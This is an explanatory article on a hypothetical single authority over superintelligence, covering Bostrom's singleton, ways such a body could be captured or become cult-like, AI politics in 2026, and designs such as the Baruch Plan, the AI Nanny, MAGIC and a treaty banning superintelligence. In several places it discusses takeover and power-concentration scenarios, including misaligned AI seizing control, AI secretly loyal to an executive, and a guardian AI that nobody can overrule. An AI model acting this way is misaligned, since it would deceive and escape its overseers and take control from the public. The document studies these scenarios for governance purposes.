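# A single authority over superintelligence: how it would govern, and how it could be captured or become cult-like

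## What a single authority over superintelligence would be

A single authority over superintelligence is a hypothetical body with exclusive or final control over the most powerful AI in the world. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. It would be well beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do essentially all the intellectual work humans do. Control is exclusive if only the authority may run a superintelligent system, and final if others may run one but the authority has the last word on what they do with it. The authority could be a company, a ministry, a treaty organisation or a committee of five people. Some proposals would also put it in charge of enhancement, meaning technology that raises human abilities or lifespan beyond the normal range, such as gene editing or brain implants.

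The idea owes much to the view that progress might become very rapid once AI does the work of improving AI, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. A developer only a few months ahead at the start could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and power large enough to dominate the world. Some people expect a single authority because they expect one developer to gain such a lead. Others want a single authority in place beforehand so that no company or state can.

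People who talk about controlling a superintelligence assume that it would be aligned, meaning that it would reliably do what people intend. Without alignment, the authority could own the computers and control access to them, but the system could still pursue other goals.

### Bostrom's singleton

The most general concept of such an authority is the singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It would also have effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach, because it would then have an equal.

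Very different arrangements could satisfy this definition, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine that no other entity is strong enough to threaten or thwart. In the republic, elected representatives would set its goals while people pursued their own ends, much as they do in a liberal state today. Bostrom points out that the machine might be almost invisible in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as basic security.

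Bostrom's oddest example is a moral code that requires its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Each new follower increases the disadvantage of staying outside, so even people who don't care about the code have a reason to adopt it. If followers can detect and punish cheats, the code may spread to everyone. If it is also detailed enough to steer the whole world's behaviour towards common goals, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton, even though it has no ruler or headquarters.

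All of these could solve global coordination problems. In a coordination problem, each party acts sensibly on its own but contributes to a result they all dislike, and nobody has the power to hold everyone to a better deal. A singleton has that power, although the definition does not require it to use the power well.

The definition also doesn't require legitimacy or accountability, which people usually expect of a government. Legitimacy is the right to rule, as distinct from the power to do so. Accountability is having to explain decisions to others who can impose consequences. Accountability to outsiders is hard to reconcile with being a singleton, because an outsider strong enough to punish it would threaten its supremacy, and a singleton can by definition prevent such threats. Any accountability must therefore come from inside, as when the voters of a world republic dismiss its government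 but keep the republic.

An authority over superintelligence need not be a singleton. For example, an agency might license every superintelligent system under a treaty that its member states can cancel. It would have final control over the technology, but it could not secure its own supremacy because the members could abolish it. A world under Bostrom's moral code would be a singleton even though no body was in charge of AI. The difference between an authority and a singleton shrinks if superintelligence confers a decisive strategic advantage, because an agency with sole command of it could refuse to disband. The members could then abolish the agency only if it was willing to obey the treaty.

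### What one agency could fix, and what it could ruin

Bostrom argues that a singleton "of a good type" could solve coordination problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. His first example is arms races. Rival states may all prefer a world without some new weapon, yet each builds it for fear that the others will, and they spend the money even if they never go to war. With a single agency in charge, there is no rival to race against. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to space colonisation, citing a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which competing colonisers use up resources that all might have shared.

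Bostrom also raises the problem of extreme inequality. A state, an elite or an individual that alone controlled superintelligence could harm the rest of humanity or take enormous resources for itself. He concedes in a parenthesis that this winner might form a singleton too. His argument therefore depends on timing, because a singleton that people set up before anyone pulls ahead could share the benefits more equally than one that a winner sets up afterwards.

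He also thinks a singleton could steer human evolution. He sees no firm reason to think evolutionary pressures always push in desirable directions, and he thinks some paths could end in a radically dystopian world. A singleton could change course by reshaping the "fitness function", which determines which traits lead to the most descendants. Controlling enhancement would be one obvious way to do this. This advantage is the easiest on the list to read as a threat, because somebody has to decide which traits are desirable.

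Some of these advantages depend on fewer assumptions than others. Even a brutal singleton would end arms races between great powers, almost by definition, because it has no rivals. It would bring a fairer division of wealth, or a better path for human evolution, only if the agency wanted that and judged well.

That dependence is behind Bostrom's main worry. States can go bad too, but when a singleton does, the whole civilisation goes bad with it: "All the eggs are in one basket." A badly run state has neighbours that can overtake it, take in its emigrants or inspire its reformers, but a bad singleton would have none. Bostrom also suggests that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could make a singleton "perpetually stable". The general term is lock-in, which means that a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes practically impossible to reverse.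 Voters put up with a one-in-ten chance of bad government when they can try again in four years, but they would have much less reason to accept those odds if they could never replace the government.

Bostrom also lists a more ordinary drawback: another layer of government could mean more bureaucracy. He leaves open whether the gains from coordination would outweigh it. He adds that trying to create a singleton by force while opponents still have significant power could itself be disastrous, and that trying to prevent one could also be harmful and risky.

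Bostrom nonetheless thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His historical evidence is a long trend towards larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international organisations. This is fairly weak support, because many states have never given way to one agency above them. The two attempts he calls the most ambitious, the League of Nations and the United Nations, each took a world war to bring about and left final authority with the states. He treats the question as open and says cryptography might work against a singleton by making strong central control harder.

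### Capture, closure and cult-like belief

Bostrom's essay does not examine how a singleton would fail. People who worry about a single authority tend to have one of three failures in mind, and often confuse them. The authority is captured when it starts to serve a narrow interest instead of the people it was set up to serve. It becomes a closed group when its rulers choose their own members and shut out outsiders and their criticism. It becomes cult-like when its leaders or doctrine cannot be questioned, it demands a lot of its members, and it makes leaving very hard.

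A body can suffer any one of these without the others. In an invented example, a commission of fifteen people has sole control of a superintelligence, which has designed a treatment that adds twenty healthy years to a life. Supplies will be short for a decade, and the commission decides who gets the treatment. National parliaments appoint the commissioners for five-year terms, and the hearings are public.

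Suppose first that most commissioners hope to work later for the company that makes the treatment, so they send the early supplies wherever the company earns most. The company has captured the commission, even though parliaments still pick the members and critics still speak at the hearings. Nobody on the commission reveres anybody, and most members see the job as a step in their career.

Now suppose the commissioners have no such hopes and share out the treatment by a fair lottery. However, they have persuaded the parliaments to let them name their own successors, and have ended the public hearings because the questions wasted time. The commission has become a closed group, but it serves the public as well as it did before. Its members share no creed, argue among themselves, and can resign with a pension.

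In the last version, parliaments still appoint members, the hearings are still public and the lottery is still fair, but the commissioners treat the founder's plan for humanity as beyond question. They work through the night, sign over most of their salaries to the cause, and lose their homes and nearly all their friends if they resign. New members arrive as sceptics and within a year talk like the rest. Commissioners listen politely to critics at hearings but never treat a criticism as a reason to doubt the plan. This commission is cult-like, even though no company profits from its decisions and outsiders choose all its members.

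These failures need different remedies. A ban on taking jobs in the industry would help with the captured commission but not with the believers, who do not want those jobs. Appointment by parliaments would reopen the closed commission, but it did not prevent capture in the commission that had it from the start. In real organisations the failures are likely to mix, because a group that has stopped listening to outsiders is less likely to hear that it serves a narrow interest or that its doctrine is wrong.

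### Where politics stands in December 2026

No single authority over superintelligence exists. The word is also confusing, because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind. An American official who speaks of managing superintelligence may therefore mean chatbots and drones. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House said that Donald Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the two governments used different names for the regular talks they had agreed to hold. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

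The United Nations General Assembly established two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance tries to build agreement among countries (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Neither body controls any AI system.

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council for safeguards. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei wanted governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, work out how to verify what models can do, and set common standards for testing. Both men also urged the world to keep the power of AI from concentrating in one company or country. They were asking for common rules over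 several developers, which is much less than a single authority.

The United States refused even that much. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". Trump had said the day before that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, instead warned against major powers that seek "digital hegemony" and recommended open-source models, which spread the technology and so work against exclusive control by anyone.

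The United States opposes an international body, but that does not commit it to keeping power over AI dispersed. When asked about working with China, Trump said "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Bostrom describes several routes to a singleton, including one agency gaining a decisive lead in AI, which requires no treaty.

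Other governments have asked for more. That week Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. Anthony Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed such calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, but wanted enforceable measures: licensing, liability for companies and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities. He addressed these demands to each country, not to a new world body. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. According to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, he argued that it was too late to ask for a pause but that institutions that set safeguards and standards would help.

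In November the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, made some progress on AI cooperation, but there was little progress globally. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the US would not allow regulation that stifled AI, though he granted that the technology had "some bad elements" (Prokerala, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should take part in any decision to begin a major military operation.

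At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked member states to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) contrasts this with the mainly self-regulatory agreement that American companies have accepted so far, which a number of top executives signed in September at Trump's invitation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

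## Why control might end up in one body, and the alternatives

A single authority could arise without any treaty if the first company or country to build AGI gained a decisive strategic advantage. That would be a sharp change from today, when no company earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

### How the first project could become a world government

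The most direct version of this argument is *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its author calls it work in progress and has no current plans to take it further. The note allows for other outcomes: progress might hit bottlenecks that let competitors catch up, a misaligned AI might take over, or governments might coordinate well.

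If alignment is achievable, the developers must decide what to align the AI to, usually by writing a document called a constitution or model specification. No document covers every case, so somebody has to settle the unclear ones and approve changes. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board. An aligned AI would then do what the board wanted, and so would later systems the project built. This argument holds however fast AI improves, but it assumes that the board keeps final authority for itself, which is likely by default but not inevitable.

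An intelligence explosion then turns AGI into superintelligence and gives the project a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought suggests that the project might quickly automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, and stop rivals from developing their own superintelligence. It admits that this is speculative and makes an exception for the case where other actors check the project quickly. Whether they could stop it in time depends on the speed, duration and concentration of the explosion.

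A small lead in time becomes a large lead in ability only if progress is fast enough. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. At the ordinary pace, a three-month lead amounts to three months of progress. If AI researchers made progress twelve times faster, the same lead would amount to three years of progress at the ordinary pace, and the second-best AI might offer no protection against the best.

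The rapid progress also has to last. If it stopped after a few weeks, the leader might have an AI that is an excellent researcher but no way to disarm anyone, and competitors could catch up while it looked for one. Finally, the project has to be able to do most of the work alone. If it needs chips from one country and data centres in another, its suppliers can refuse to help or demand access to the AI in return. Forethought concedes that nobody knows how fast, sustained and concentrated an intelligence explosion would be. It considers one fairly likely, but says only that we can't rule out an extreme version.

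If all this happens, the project decides what comes next for the world. It could publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run the AI, or give them to political leaders, but nobody could force it to do either. This last step requires the project to keep its lead long enough to use it, because a rival that reached the same level a month later could start bargaining again.

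A project's chances of becoming a world government also depend on who runs it. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become one, because its own government has far more hard power, can monitor it, and can take it over by force. A government project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips until it shared the model weights. An alliance of governments would be harder to restrain, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside.

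This reasoning is in tension with Forethought's recommendations. If the first project may end up ruling the world, Forethought would rather have a coalition of democracies run it under a temporary agreement, so that the other members could resist any that turned authoritarian. But such a coalition is more likely than a company to end up ruling the world. Forethought is in effect accepting a higher chance of world government so that any such government would be better. It holds these views weakly and has not weighed them against considerations outside this scenario.

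Cotra is less confident that governments could restrain their own companies. She expects the police and the military to need advanced AI to defend against other people's AI, and in a fast intelligence explosion only one company might have an AI good enough. If the company had trained that AI to be loyal to the chief executive, the government would be relying on AI that secretly served someone else. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. A government would therefore have to step in before it came to depend on the company, when many officials would still doubt the danger. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a few insiders in a government project could also use AI to seize power.

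### An estimate of the odds

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Stefan Torges (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and somebody solves alignment.

More than half of that risk involves a head of government. In one of the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. Torges gives only about 8% to the routes that depend on the leader of an AI company, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government. Forethought reasons the same way, but this isn't independent support, because Torges published the estimates in Forethought's newsletter.

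The figures are largely Torges's own judgement. Torges combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can help a forecaster avoid contradictions, but it can't correct a bad guess about, for example, how soon a government would notice that a company was becoming dangerous. Torges gives wide ranges around the numbers, so the difference between 23% and 15% or 35% should not matter much.

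The two assumptions matter more. If there is a 50% chance that both hold, the estimate implies only about an 11.5% chance that they hold and fewer than 25 people end up in control. The other 50% includes futures in which misaligned AI takes over. The 23% figure is also about how few people are in control, which is different from whether there is a single authority. A treaty body that answered to a hundred parliaments would be a single authority, but control would rest with more than a couple of dozen people. Two dictators who divided the world between them would fit Torges's description without forming a single authority.

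### Private companies under government rules

The alternative closest to present practice is to let private companies build advanced AI and have governments regulate them. Regulation can be very strict without public ownership. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, gives the example of American defence companies such as Lockheed Martin. The government is their main customer, controls security clearances, places employees in their plants to monitor production, and can require them to prioritise its orders.

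The US government has asked much less of AI companies. The commitment that executives signed at the White House in September 2026 was only "morally binding". It recommended internal controls and left audits to the companies' own boards. The commentator James Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority would receive reports or impose sanctions.

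Better rules might still come too late, because officials need time to draft and vet them, and in an intelligence explosion the technology could change completely before they finished. Bostrom compares the problem to a military campaign, which depends on commanders who can respond to events. He suggests that a government task force could meet with the company regularly, or that officials could work inside it. The more power these officials had, the more the arrangement would resemble a government project.

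Cotra proposes two rules that would limit a company's power without transferring it to the state. Companies would have to sell outsiders any model they use internally, so they could not keep the strongest AI for themselves. They would also have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. An outside body would need to verify that companies followed both rules. Even then, private development would leave many early decisions to unelected people, and foreigners would have little say.

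### Open global investment

To address that last problem, Bostrom proposes an open global investment model, which keeps AI development in companies but encourages people, governments and charities all over the world to own shares in them. In his most detailed example, an American company called AGI Corp sells shares to almost anyone, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any single country. The US government can still pass safety laws and block dangerous products, but it promises not to nationalise the company or force foreign shareholders to sell.

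Investors might reasonably doubt that promise once the company became enormously valuable. Bostrom suggests placing some of its data centres abroad, where the US could not easily seize them. American data centres could also have a remote shutdown system that foreign governments control together. For instance, twelve governments might hold keys, and the computers might stop only if at least eight withheld approval, so no country could stop them alone.

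The model relies on property rights because they are long established and better tested than any new body for governing AI. Wealthy and politically powerful shareholders would have a personal reason to defend the company against seizure. Rival countries might race a little less desperately if their own citizens stood to profit from an American success, although Bostrom admits that this would not currently be enough to make them abandon their own projects. He also expects a company to be faster to set up than a treaty project like Intelsat, an intergovernmental satellite consortium.

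Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer to the world than nationalisation, since Americans are only 4.2% of its population. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. If a fraction *p* of the population owns everything in equal parts, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. An AI project owned equally by all Americans would therefore score 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92, which is still very unequal, but slightly less so.

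Those figures describe who would receive the profits, but control depends on votes. In Bostrom's illustration, an ordinary share has one vote and a founder's share might have 1,000. If 1% of the shares were founders' shares and the rest were ordinary, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer votes to be widely spread too, but the model doesn't guarantee it. People too poor to buy shares would depend on a government or charity to buy some for them.

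Forethought's worries about companies also apply here. A chief executive who controls AGI could outwit the board, collude with the largest shareholders, or ignore them all. Shareholders have power because courts enforce their rights, and a company with a decisive strategic advantage would not need to fear a court. Bostrom intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, and hopes that superintelligent advisers could help people design something better afterwards.

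He also leaves open whether there should be one such company or several. If there were only one, governments could subsidise AGI Corp, restrict its competitors' access to chips and let it buy those competitors. This would be another way to create a single authority, though one owned by investors from many countries. Having several companies would be much closer to the present situation.

### A partnership of middle powers

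Buying shares would still leave most countries dependent on AI from elsewhere. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that countries other than the US and China build advanced AI together. The proposal is aimed at what the memo calls "bridge powers", countries that have plenty of researchers, data and computing hardware, but not enough to compete alone.

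Abecassis and colleagues think these countries must otherwise choose between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese AI, the supplier can copy sensitive data, withhold its best models or cut off the service. If they avoid it, their economies and armed forces may fall behind.

They are far behind in hardware. By the memo's figures, in October 2025 the US had computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. The US therefore had almost fourteen times as much as those six combined. The EU was planning five large centres with more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. Partners could share the cost of training a model, which does not rise with the number of people who later use it. Abecassis and colleagues project that between 2025 and 2028 the cost of a leading training run will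 rise from about $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion, and that of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These projections extend past trends, and the memo's notes advise caution about them.

The memo is more optimistic about recruiting researchers. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 either come from or work in countries other than the US and China. But this count includes people who have already left for American employers. They might have a reason to go home, but the count doesn't show how many would. Abecassis and colleagues hope to attract researchers with good salaries, large computers, and a commitment to responsible development under shared control.

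The partnership would give up sole control of advanced AI, and it might never lead. Abecassis and colleagues think it would still be worthwhile, because members would have guaranteed access to good models and more influence over global rules. This seems right if AI progresses steadily. But in a fast intelligence explosion, a partnership a few months behind could be nearly as powerless as countries with no project. It would also depend on American companies for much of its hardware, so the US could hold it back by restricting exports.

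### Several rival projects

These arrangements don't rule each other out. A world with several projects at about the same level would have some protection against domination by any one of them, and it might also preserve more variety in moral views. *The value of moral diversity* links concentrated power to a loss of this variety among the people who shape the future. People with different values can make moral trades, each giving way on what matters less to them, and disagreement plausibly makes them think harder about their own views.

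The main drawback of competition between developers is reduced safety. A developer that finds signs of misalignment may need months to investigate, and Bostrom points out that it is much less able to pause when less cautious competitors are close behind. Cotra makes the same objection to deliberately keeping companies level, and adds that it would be hard to do. A regulator would have to judge correctly how far ahead the leader was, and either slow it down or pass its secrets to competitors.

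More projects could also mean more chances for somebody to build catastrophic weapons. If superintelligence makes attack much easier than defence, governments will need to know what every project is doing and be able to stop any of them. A body that could do this everywhere would have much of the power that rival projects were supposed to keep any single body from having.

Competition could also weaken humanity without producing a dictator. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests because they needed people to take part. As AI becomes better at almost every job, companies and governments that keep humans involved will lose out to those that don't. The winners can then use their wealth to shift laws and public opinion towards replacing more people. People could keep the right to vote but lose most of their influence,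 even if a dozen AI companies were competing fiercely.

### Whether central control is a choice

Some people think superintelligence will end the balance of power no matter who builds it. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview for 80,000 Hours that he expects a handful of superintelligent systems to control practically everything, including robot armies and the information people see. He gives humanity a 25–30% chance of a better future, in which countries coordinate, use hardware to verify agreements, and decide democratically what values the AI should have. He accepts that a few systems would have enormous power even in this future, so he focuses on who gets to set their values.

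*Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* gives another reason to expect concentration. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could work slowly. AI agents could do these jobs and be far more loyal. If so, dividing superintelligence among five companies would protect the companies from one another much more than it would protect everyone else.

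The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued in July 2026 that central control is a choice, not something the technology forces. Several of the proposals above also treat it as a choice. A legislature can require companies to sell their best models, a country that makes chip components can refuse to supply a dangerous project, and developers can write a constitution that limits their own board. These measures work only while the leading project still depends on other people or has reason to fear them.

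The close race between the leading companies supports Barak's view for now, since none is far enough ahead to dictate terms. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen in an intelligence explosion. An explosion could begin when the race is just as close and, by Cotra's reasoning, turn a lead of a few months into dominance. Governments that want to keep the choice open would therefore have to act while the companies still look evenly matched.

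## Four proposed designs for a single authority

Governments have tried before to put a dangerous new technology under one international body. In June 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Anyone designing an authority over superintelligence faces many of the same choices.

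### The Baruch Plan

*The Baruch Plan* (Atomic Archive, 1946), a speech by Baruch, proposed that the Authority control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. The Authority would run every plant that made dangerous amounts of fissionable material, the fuel for a bomb, and own what those plants produced. Only the Authority could research atomic explosives. Countries and their citizens could still use research reactors, make radioactive tracers and generate some power under licence.

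Baruch gave two reasons for such a broad monopoly. An agency that led the world in atomic science would be better at recognising misuse. Inspection would also be simpler, because any dangerous plant outside the Authority would be illegal, whatever its owner claimed to use it for. But countries would be tempted to seize the Authority's own plants. Baruch estimated that a country that seized one might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

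He therefore wanted punishment to be swift. The UN Charter allowed penalties only if the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France all agreed, so any of the five could veto its own punishment. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to do this if it broke the atomic rules. He proposed no other change to the veto.

The Soviet Union rejected this, and also the proposed order of steps. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith, reported that month. President Truman would not give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviets could not build their own, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Each side was in effect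 asking the other to take the first risk. Soviet diplomats also complained that the United States could always count on a majority, so an authority without vetoes would be under American control.

The commission adopted the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). Support was weaker than the vote implied. *Time* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked American inflexibility, and that only Australia and Brazil still backed Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown. The plan was dead by early 1947, according to the US Department of Energy. The United States and the Soviet Union continued their bomb programmes.

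Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from this period that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. That is encouraging for today's designers, but the Baruch Plan had broad support and still failed without Soviet agreement.

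### The AI Nanny

In the most extreme modern design, the authority is a machine. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, proposes an AI that would protect people from dangerous technology until they worked out how to safely create something far more powerful. This AI nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, which Goertzel considers only mildly superhuman.

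Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technological progress, and that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable even if it were possible. As technology improves, he argues, small groups can do more damage with less money and skill, and governments are too slow to watch them all. He also thinks a limited guardian would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that stays friendly while it rewrites itself. If all this is right, building the guardian first is probably a good idea.

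He sees two conceivable ways to install the Nanny. The most powerful governments could cooperate far more closely than they do now, or one party could build it and switch it on without asking anyone. These are very different politically, because in the second case a single developer would choose the goals everyone else has to live under.

The Nanny would be connected to surveillance systems worldwide and control robot factories, self-driving cars and a huge number of robots. Its goals would include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods. It would also have to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals. That requirement would give it a monopoly on superintelligence without a law, since it could stop anyone who tried to build a rival.

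The AI would make the decisions, not a human institution. Goertzel would give it a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. The AI would predict their opinion rather than put its plans to a vote, and nobody could overrule a bad prediction. It should also be open to thoughtful humans who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals, though Goertzel admits that it could misunderstand this instruction too.

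He wants an open, international and democratic process to develop the Nanny, so its design would not be secret. Once it was running, privacy would be a problem mainly for the people living under it.

Within 200 years, the Nanny would have to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI rather than a human government. Goertzel calls the number somewhat arbitrary. If nobody had learned to build a safe successor by then, people might launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries.

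Goertzel is unusually frank about the drawbacks. He agrees that the idea is "odious", and compares it to government, which he also finds odious but necessary. He considers the possibility that someone notices a fatal flaw after the Nanny has started, when it is too late to undo the mistake, and answers only "Oops." To the worry that the AI might become a tyrant, he replies that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and need not corrupt machines. This is reasonable, but an AI can do great harm without becoming greedy if its builders wrote the goals badly.

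He also concedes that the builders might include a secret override that made the Nanny obey only them. He thinks they would have reason not to, because anyone who suspected there was one might capture and torture them for the password. This is a poor deterrent, because builders who secretly commanded the world's robots and surveillance systems would be very hard to capture.

### MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a design much closer to Baruch's Authority. An international laboratory would be the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully develop advanced AI. Elsewhere, a moratorium would prohibit training runs above a computing limit. Member states would require cloud companies to block such runs and would restrict exports of advanced chips. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, could continue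 as before.

They argue for a monopoly because testing a finished model may be too late. An AI could gain dangerous abilities while developers are still training it, so somebody has to watch the whole process and be able to stop it. Safer designs would also probably be less capable at first, and in an open market customers would prefer the unsafe ones. A monopoly could build the safer designs anyway without losing customers to a competitor.

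MAGIC would start with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and try to make them provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more capable. If not, it would stop and wait for new ideas. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific, perhaps a cure for cancer or a way to lengthen life. MAGIC would later move on to powerful general-purpose AI that could automate much of the economy, but only if its systems seemed safe enough.

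The United States and China could lead the founding coalition, and any other country could join. The process might begin with national bans in the United States and a few other countries, and these bans would later become a treaty. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether this is politically feasible.

The plan also has no voting rule. This is a serious gap because somebody has to make difficult judgements about whether a safety proof is good enough, when to move from medical research to general-purpose AI, and which discoveries to release. The answers could be very different if the laboratory's director decided, or a council of all the members, or just the United States and China.

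The laboratory would be among the most secure facilities on Earth and cut off from the internet. Its scientists would work in separate compartments under strict confidentiality rules, and even researchers from member countries would see its work only after vetting. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as a precedent because it kept its purpose secret with 130,000 people working on it at its peak. However, Soviet spies inside the project passed its secrets to Moscow.

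The drawbacks they concede are mostly about efficiency. One central laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many groups with different approaches, so they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, though this would be somewhat less secure. They also admit that broad membership conflicts with secrecy, so they would let many countries join the moratorium but few people take part in the most advanced research.

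Most members would give up the right to build advanced AI and depend on a laboratory whose work they could not see. Hausenloy and colleagues don't discuss what would happen if the people in charge of MAGIC abused its monopoly. They consider it an improvement on the present situation, in which a few companies develop AI in secret. It may be, but governments and competitors can resist those companies, while MAGIC would have no competitors and no set date for closing.

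### An agreement not to build superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose forbidding everyone, including the authority, from building superintelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Automated training sets the billions of numerical weights that determine a modern AI's behaviour, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the AI a particular goal. If this is right, Goertzel's plan fails at the first step, because it needs an AI whose goals its builders can write down and install.

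The draft agreement would put the United States and China in charge as the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The Council would oversee a Coalition Technical Body, and would appoint and could dismiss its director-general. This body would propose and apply the detailed rules. In urgent cases, the director-general could change some of them for thirty days without waiting for approval.

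No country could train an AI above a certain computing limit, and smaller but still substantial training runs would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Owners could keep their AI chips but would have to house all but small clusters in monitored facilities. The agreement would also ban research that made AI more capable or easier to train in secret. The technical body could grant exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine. It would have a monopoly on granting permission but would not develop AI itself.

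The Council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. This restores the veto that Baruch tried to remove. The Council would have to approve any surprise inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. To compensate, Scher and colleagues would let both countries use their own spies and satellites to check on each other. The technical body would also have to give both countries everything it learned.

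If that failed, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. These should be a last resort, with a public explanation and no attempt to seize territory or change a government. The Council would not have to approve them in advance but would review them afterwards. If the consensus rule applies to that review, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. In practice, then, the main restraint on each of the two leading powers would be the other's willingness to use force.

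The agreement is more open than MAGIC with the two leading powers, but about as closed to everyone else. The two powers' inspectors could examine the code and data for the larger permitted training runs. The technical body would protect state and commercial secrets, but could publish details if the director-general thought this might reduce the risk of extinction. People who reported hidden chips or banned research would have a right to protection and could seek asylum abroad.

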